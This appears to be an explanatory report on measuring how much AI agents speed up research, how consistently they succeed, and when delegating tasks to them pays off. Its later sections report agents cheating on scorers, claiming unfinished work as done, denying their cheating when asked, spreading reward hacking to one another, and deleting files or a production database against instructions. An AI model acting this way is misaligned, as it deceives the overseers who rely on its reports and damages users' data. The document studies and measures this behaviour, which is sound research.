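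Many developers also now run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to interpret. Suppose three tasks would take a developer an hour each by hand, and three agents working in parallel finish them all after 90 minutes. Each task took 50% longer than it would have by hand, but the three together took half as long, and the developer may have spent part of that time on something else.

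METR is changing the design of the study and has tried alternatives, including software that analyzes transcripts of agents' sessions to estimate the time saved. These estimates avoid the problem of developers refusing to work by hand, but they have no comparison group, so they depend on a guess about how long the work would have taken without the agent.

Developers' own estimates are easier to collect than measured times but less reliable, as the gap between the two showed in 2025. In May, METR (2026) raised this problem in its review of an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, the coarseness and framing of its questions, and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers.

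OpenAI's November report also included a survey with 101 respondents. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Taken literally, this means that 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without them, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. But the question was hypothetical, so the answers are better evidence that researchers value agents than of how much agents speed up their work.

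### From more code to better models

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

Google DeepMind's figures from the same month seem much more modest, but they are compatible with the other company's. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). If an engineer asks for a change, corrects it twice and approves the third version, AI has written all of the code, but the change still counts toward the 88%.

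A third measure is the share of research and development that AI leads. Anthropic estimates that Claude's share had reached 26% by August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and that the estimate weights each task by the human time it takes. Leading in this sense is close to level 4 on Epoch AI's proposed automation scale, which runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. For example, Claude might diagnose a broken data pipeline, repair and test it, and then ask an engineer whether to deploy the repair. Some of the ratings behind the 26% come from Claude itself, which is a reason for caution because agents tend to overrate their own work.

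| What the company counts | Latest figure | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' running time, OpenAI | 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day | Activity |
| Code written by AI, Anthropic | Over 90% | Activity |
| Code changes with no human steering or contribution, Google DeepMind | About 12% | Independence |
| Research and development work led by AI, Anthropic | 26% | Independence |
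| Delegated tasks of 2 to 4 hours completed unaided, OpenAI | 46% | Task success |

#### Activity

Activity has grown fastest, but it is the weakest evidence of progress. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, the figure rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. OpenAI says such increases can reflect more work, but also more expensive models or changes in how the models and their scaffolds behave. An agent that repeats the same failed command overnight also increases its researcher's running time and bill.

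Experiment counts measure research somewhat more directly than counts of code or tokens. In August the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but the company also had far more computing power by then, so agents may not account for the whole increase. The clearest sign that agents help with daily work, though a small one, is that attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours several OpenAI teams held for researchers with technical problems. One team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI does not think the questions moved to another channel staffed by people.

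Counting finished results can also mislead, because some may later prove wrong. On October 6, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others.

#### Why faster coding doesn't speed up research as much

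If agents make a share f of the work s times faster and leave the rest alone, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Suppose writing code took a third of an engineer's time in 2024 and now goes 45 times faster. The engineer gets through the same work only about 1.5 times as fast, because the other two thirds takes as long as before. Likewise, if Claude did its 26% of Anthropic's research instantly and nobody had to supervise it, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

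The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and cheap agents make it worthwhile to try experiments that nobody would have had time for. It could also be smaller, because people have to supervise the agents and experiments still have to wait for chips. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main limit on progress.

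Choosing what to work on seems to be one of those tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text OpenAI's agents produced between January and August, while technical help and monitoring runs grew noticeably. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. But they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. This change happened within a few months, though the evidence for it comes from interviews rather than measurement.

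#### Whether the models are improving faster

The evidence conflicts on whether AI's help with research has sped up progress in the models themselves. Decrypt reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in October. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the change came very recently or the index doesn't capture it.

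METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that models at Anthropic were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and about 80% of the acceleration is tentatively attributed to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well that evidence supports these conclusions.

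## Repeatability and the cost of checking

Two agents with the same average success rate can be very different to work with. Suppose one always succeeds on four tasks out of five and always fails on the fifth, while the other has an 80% chance of success on every task. An employer would soon learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but any task given to the second might fail.

### Every attempt or any attempt

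Pass^k requires all k attempts at a task to succeed, while pass@k requires only one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass^k is pᵏ. A benchmark averages either figure over its tasks. The two agents look like this:

| | Always right on four tasks in five | 80% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@8 | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| Pass^8 | 80% | 17% |
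| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The last row gives a measure from Rabanser and colleagues, the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. It is 1 if each task always has the same outcome and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time on every task. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

Pass@k is the relevant figure when someone can easily pick out the good attempt, as a programmer with a set of tests can. A shop answering customers can't select among attempts this way. If eight people ask for the same refund, all eight should get the right answer, and pass^8 measures how often that happens.

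Researchers estimate pass^k from n trials as the chance that k of them, drawn at random, are all successes. For 8 successes in 10 trials and k = 3, that is 56/120, or 47%. Cubing the observed 80% success rate would give 51%, which is slightly too high. With few trials, the results for a single task can be extreme. *AM-Bench* (2026) points out that two successes and one failure give a pass@3 of 100% and a pass^3 of 0%.

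Averages can hide this variation because good and bad luck on different tasks cancel out. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents make programs run faster, had eight agents do every task three times. The standard deviation between rounds was 0.6 to 3.9 points for an agent's overall score, but 6.9 to 13.2 points for its score on any one task. The ranking of the agents barely changed, so a leaderboard would have looked quite stable even to a user whose results differed noticeably from day to day.

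### Customer service in 2024

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to test customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy to follow and tools for looking up and changing records. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the company's database is in the correct state, so an agent that promises a refund but never enters it fails.

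The retail part has 115 tasks, such as returns, exchanges and changes of address, in a shop with 1,000 orders. The airline part has 50 tasks involving bookings and refunds. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks. Its pass^8 in retail was below 25%.

Those scores are now out of date, but newer benchmarks still build on the design. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the successor τ²-bench adds telecom support tasks in which the customer can also use tools, so the agent has to work with a customer who is making changes at the same time. *CAST* (2026) describes another extension, τ-trait, which gives the simulated customers different personalities and adds telehealth.

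### Everyday tasks in November 2026

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) provide much more recent figures in *ShellBench*. They wrote 100 everyday tasks based on more than 10 million requests that users of personal assistants had agreed to share. Each task comes with a folder of files (a median of 188), some of them out of date or contradictory. They ran twelve models on every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort in five scaffolds, except for one model that they ran in only four, for a total of 53,100 runs.

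| | At least one success in three | Average | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 61.2% | 44.4% | 28.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.1% | 62.5% | 48.8% |

Astra had the highest average but failed nearly four in ten attempts. Subtracting across its row shows that it passed all three attempts on 49% of tasks, failed all three on 25% and had mixed results on 26%. If it had the same 62.5% chance of passing every task, it would have passed all three attempts on only 24% of them. Astra is therefore somewhat closer to the predictable agent than to the erratic one. Three attempts can miss a lot of inconsistency, though, because an agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass it three times in a row 73% of the time.

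Some of the inconsistency comes from the grading. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 90 of the 100 tasks. When the researchers had 40 unchanged submissions graded repeatedly, 6 got both a pass and a fail.

The grading is also strict, since a run passes only if it meets every criterion. In one task, the agent must find a restaurant that all the guests can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that support the choice. The agent chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs, but only 152 runs passed. In 331 runs, it failed solely because it did not name the required files.

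The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of scaffold. Models averaged between 18.8% and 62.5%, while scaffolds averaged between 42.9% and 45.2%. Scaffolds had a smaller effect here than in the experiments on SWE-agent and OSWorld 2.0, perhaps because all five are mature products that provide what a model needs. A particular scaffold could still lower an individual model's score. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored nine points lower in Claude Code than it did on average.

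GPT-6.1 Sol scored 61.4%, slightly below Astra, at an estimated 19 cents per run against Astra's $1.10. Five Sol runs would cost less than one Astra run, which is good value if the user can tell which of the five is right.

### A working day without supervision

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) gives agents a whole day's work. It simulates 56 companies, each with nine business systems, 15 colleagues and a nine-hour workday. The agent handles routine requests and runs a project across departments, parts of which only colleagues can complete. The company handbook has 29 documents, and new tasks and events can arrive during the day (EconoTimes, *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays*, 2026). Software checks the outcome, and a day counts as a success only if the agent meets every responsibility and takes no prohibited action.

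Claude Fable 5.2 completed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models completed less than 20%.

The all-or-nothing rule magnifies the gap, as it does on Agents' Last Exam. If a day consisted of 20 independent duties, Fable 5.2 would get 98.2% of them right, and a model that completed 20% of days would get 92.3% right. The weaker model would therefore make about four times as many errors.

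Two related tests suggest where the errors come from. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* reports a test of three agent systems in which completion fell from 16.7% to 8.7% as the number of simultaneous tasks rose from 12 to 46. Those systems are older and much weaker, but handling several tasks at once is also a large part of an ORGWorld day.

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) looks more closely at how agents work with colleagues. Each of its 101 programming assignments starts with a brief handoff, and the agent has to collect the remaining requirements from workplace records and 26 simulated colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but got only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, the agents often failed to follow up.

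The two best models passed about 63% of the tests but finished fewer than 8% of the assignments. Giving Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, all the requirements at the start raised the share of tests passed by about 16 points, but they finished no more assignments. Asking better questions would therefore not be enough, because an agent also has to keep track of every requirement until it has built and checked it. This is plausibly what the leaders on ORGWorld do better, though the evidence comes from a different test.

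### Failures that look like successes

In *SWE-CoWork*, 31% of the requirements that agents reported as completed failed their tests. A manager who relied on the agents' reports would have missed all of these failures.

Correct work can also do harm. Of the ShellBench runs that met every criterion for correctness, 9.9% broke a safety rule. In one task, a private calendar entry helps the agent choose a clinic appointment, but the agent must not reveal the entry in its reply. In another, on freight bills, 40.3% of submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. The overall safety figures are harder to interpret because some of the rules also penalize omissions, such as not saying who will collect a child from school.

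Some agents make failed work look successful by cheating. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

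| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough because there were only 25 scenarios. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact place among the leaders is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance. The rates also depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose, and a firm's own work may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat.

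Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor check. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% of the agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Failures may therefore come in clusters at a firm whose agents share a record of past work, and the firm should delete cheats from that record as well as reject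 them.

### What a delegated task costs

The calculation from GDPval in the first section assumed that the expert who reviews an agent's work catches every failure. Dropping that assumption gives a more general rule. Delegating a task pays when

a + v + (1 − q) × [c × r + (1 − c) × L] < h.

Here h is the cost of having a person do the task, a is the cost of running the agent, and v is the cost of checking its work. The agent succeeds with probability q. The check catches a share c of the agent's failures. Each caught failure costs r to repair, and each missed failure causes a loss of L. h, a, v, r and L all have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of an employee's time.

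OpenAI's agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so take q = 0.46 and h = 180 minutes. Let a failed task cost the full 180 minutes to redo, let checking take 30 minutes and catch everything, and ignore the agent's running cost. The expected cost is

30 + 0.54 × 180 ≈ 127 minutes.

Delegation saves 53 minutes per task, even though the agent fails more often than it succeeds. Failures that the check misses could erase that saving. The next table gives the expected time in minutes. Above 180, the firm would do better without the agent.

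| Loss from a missed failure | Check catches 99% | Check catches 90% | Check catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 127 | 127 | 127 |
| 10 hours | 129 | 150 | 241 |
| 40 hours | 139 | 247 | 727 |

The first row is constant because a missed failure there adds no more time than a repair. In the last row, a check that catches nine in ten failures turns a 53-minute saving into a 67-minute loss.

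ShellBench gives one measured value of c. Koc and colleagues compared their AI judge with human graders on a sample of individual criteria, and the judge caught 64 of the 76 failures that people had found, or 84%. With that value, delegation in the example stops saving time once a missed failure loses more than about 13 hours. The judge also rejected 16 of the 202 criteria that people had passed. The formula leaves out these false alarms, which at the same rate would add about seven minutes per task if each led someone to redo good work. Both rates are for individual criteria, and a judge's verdict on a whole task could be more or less accurate.

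Slower checking can be worth the time. Suppose a 60-minute review catches 99% of failures, while the 30-minute review catches 90%. If a missed failure adds 40 hours, the longer review cuts the expected time from 247 minutes to 169 and makes delegation worthwhile again. If a missed failure adds only 10 hours, the longer review raises the expected time from 150 minutes to 159.

Cheating lowers c, because a cheat is usually designed to pass the check. Two agents might both succeed on 46% of tasks, with each missed failure wasting 10 hours. If the first agent fails openly and the reviewer catches 95% of its failures, each task takes 139 minutes on average. If half of the second agent's failures are cheats and the reviewer catches only 30% of those, the average is 212 minutes. The two agents would rank equally on a benchmark that reported only success rates.

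Predictable failures also take up less of a firm's time. The two agents described earlier both average 80%. As before, we assume that a check takes 30 minutes and catches 90% of failures, and that a missed failure takes up 40 hours. Once the firm knows which fifth of the tasks the first agent always fails, it can give those to a person, and the average time per task is then 60 minutes. With the second agent, nobody knows which tasks to hold back, and the average is 110 minutes.

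The formula works with averages, so it suits losses that a firm can absorb many times over and is less suited to rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good behavior in 99% of runs can't offset a catastrophe in the other 1%. For such cases, a firm would do better to restrict what the agent can access than to estimate L.

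### Why half right can be enough for code

A 50% success rate can be valuable in one job and useless in another. The figures below are invented and given in minutes, with the agent's running cost again set to zero.

| | Bug fix | Supplier payment | Legal filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a person to do it | 180 | 10 | 600 |
| Time to check it | 10 | 8 | 300 |
| Share of failures caught | 95% | 90% | 95% |
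| Time to repair a caught failure | 180 | 10 | 600 |
| Loss from a missed failure | 300 | 600 | 20,000 |
| Expected cost at 50% success | 103 | 43 | 1,085 |
| Success rate needed to break even | 9% | 97% | 81% |

For the bug fix, tests do most of the checking, and a programmer who finds a missed mistake later can usually restore the old version, so an agent that succeeds one time in ten would just about be worth using. Tests also make it practical to run several attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds half the time, at least one of three will succeed 87.5% of the time, and the tests can usually identify it.

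Having an agent enter payments saves almost no time, because a person can enter one quickly. Checking a payment properly means looking up the invoice, the amount and the supplier's bank details, which is most of the work. Even if the check caught every mistake, using an agent that was right half the time would take 13 minutes of a person's time per payment instead of 10. Extra attempts don't help either, because the agent must not pay the supplier three times, and choosing among three proposed payments means going back to the invoice.

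A legal filing takes long enough to prepare that an AI system could save time, but a reviewer has to read every authority it cites and compare every claim with the evidence. A 300-minute review cancels all the time saved at a 50% success rate, even if the reviewer catches every mistake. A missed deadline or an invented precedent causes further losses that later corrections cannot fully undo.

Firms can change some of these numbers without waiting for a better model. If the manufacturer held every payment for a day before the bank released it, someone could cancel a wrong one in perhaps 30 minutes instead of spending ten hours recovering the money. The agent would then break even at a success rate of 83% instead of 97%.
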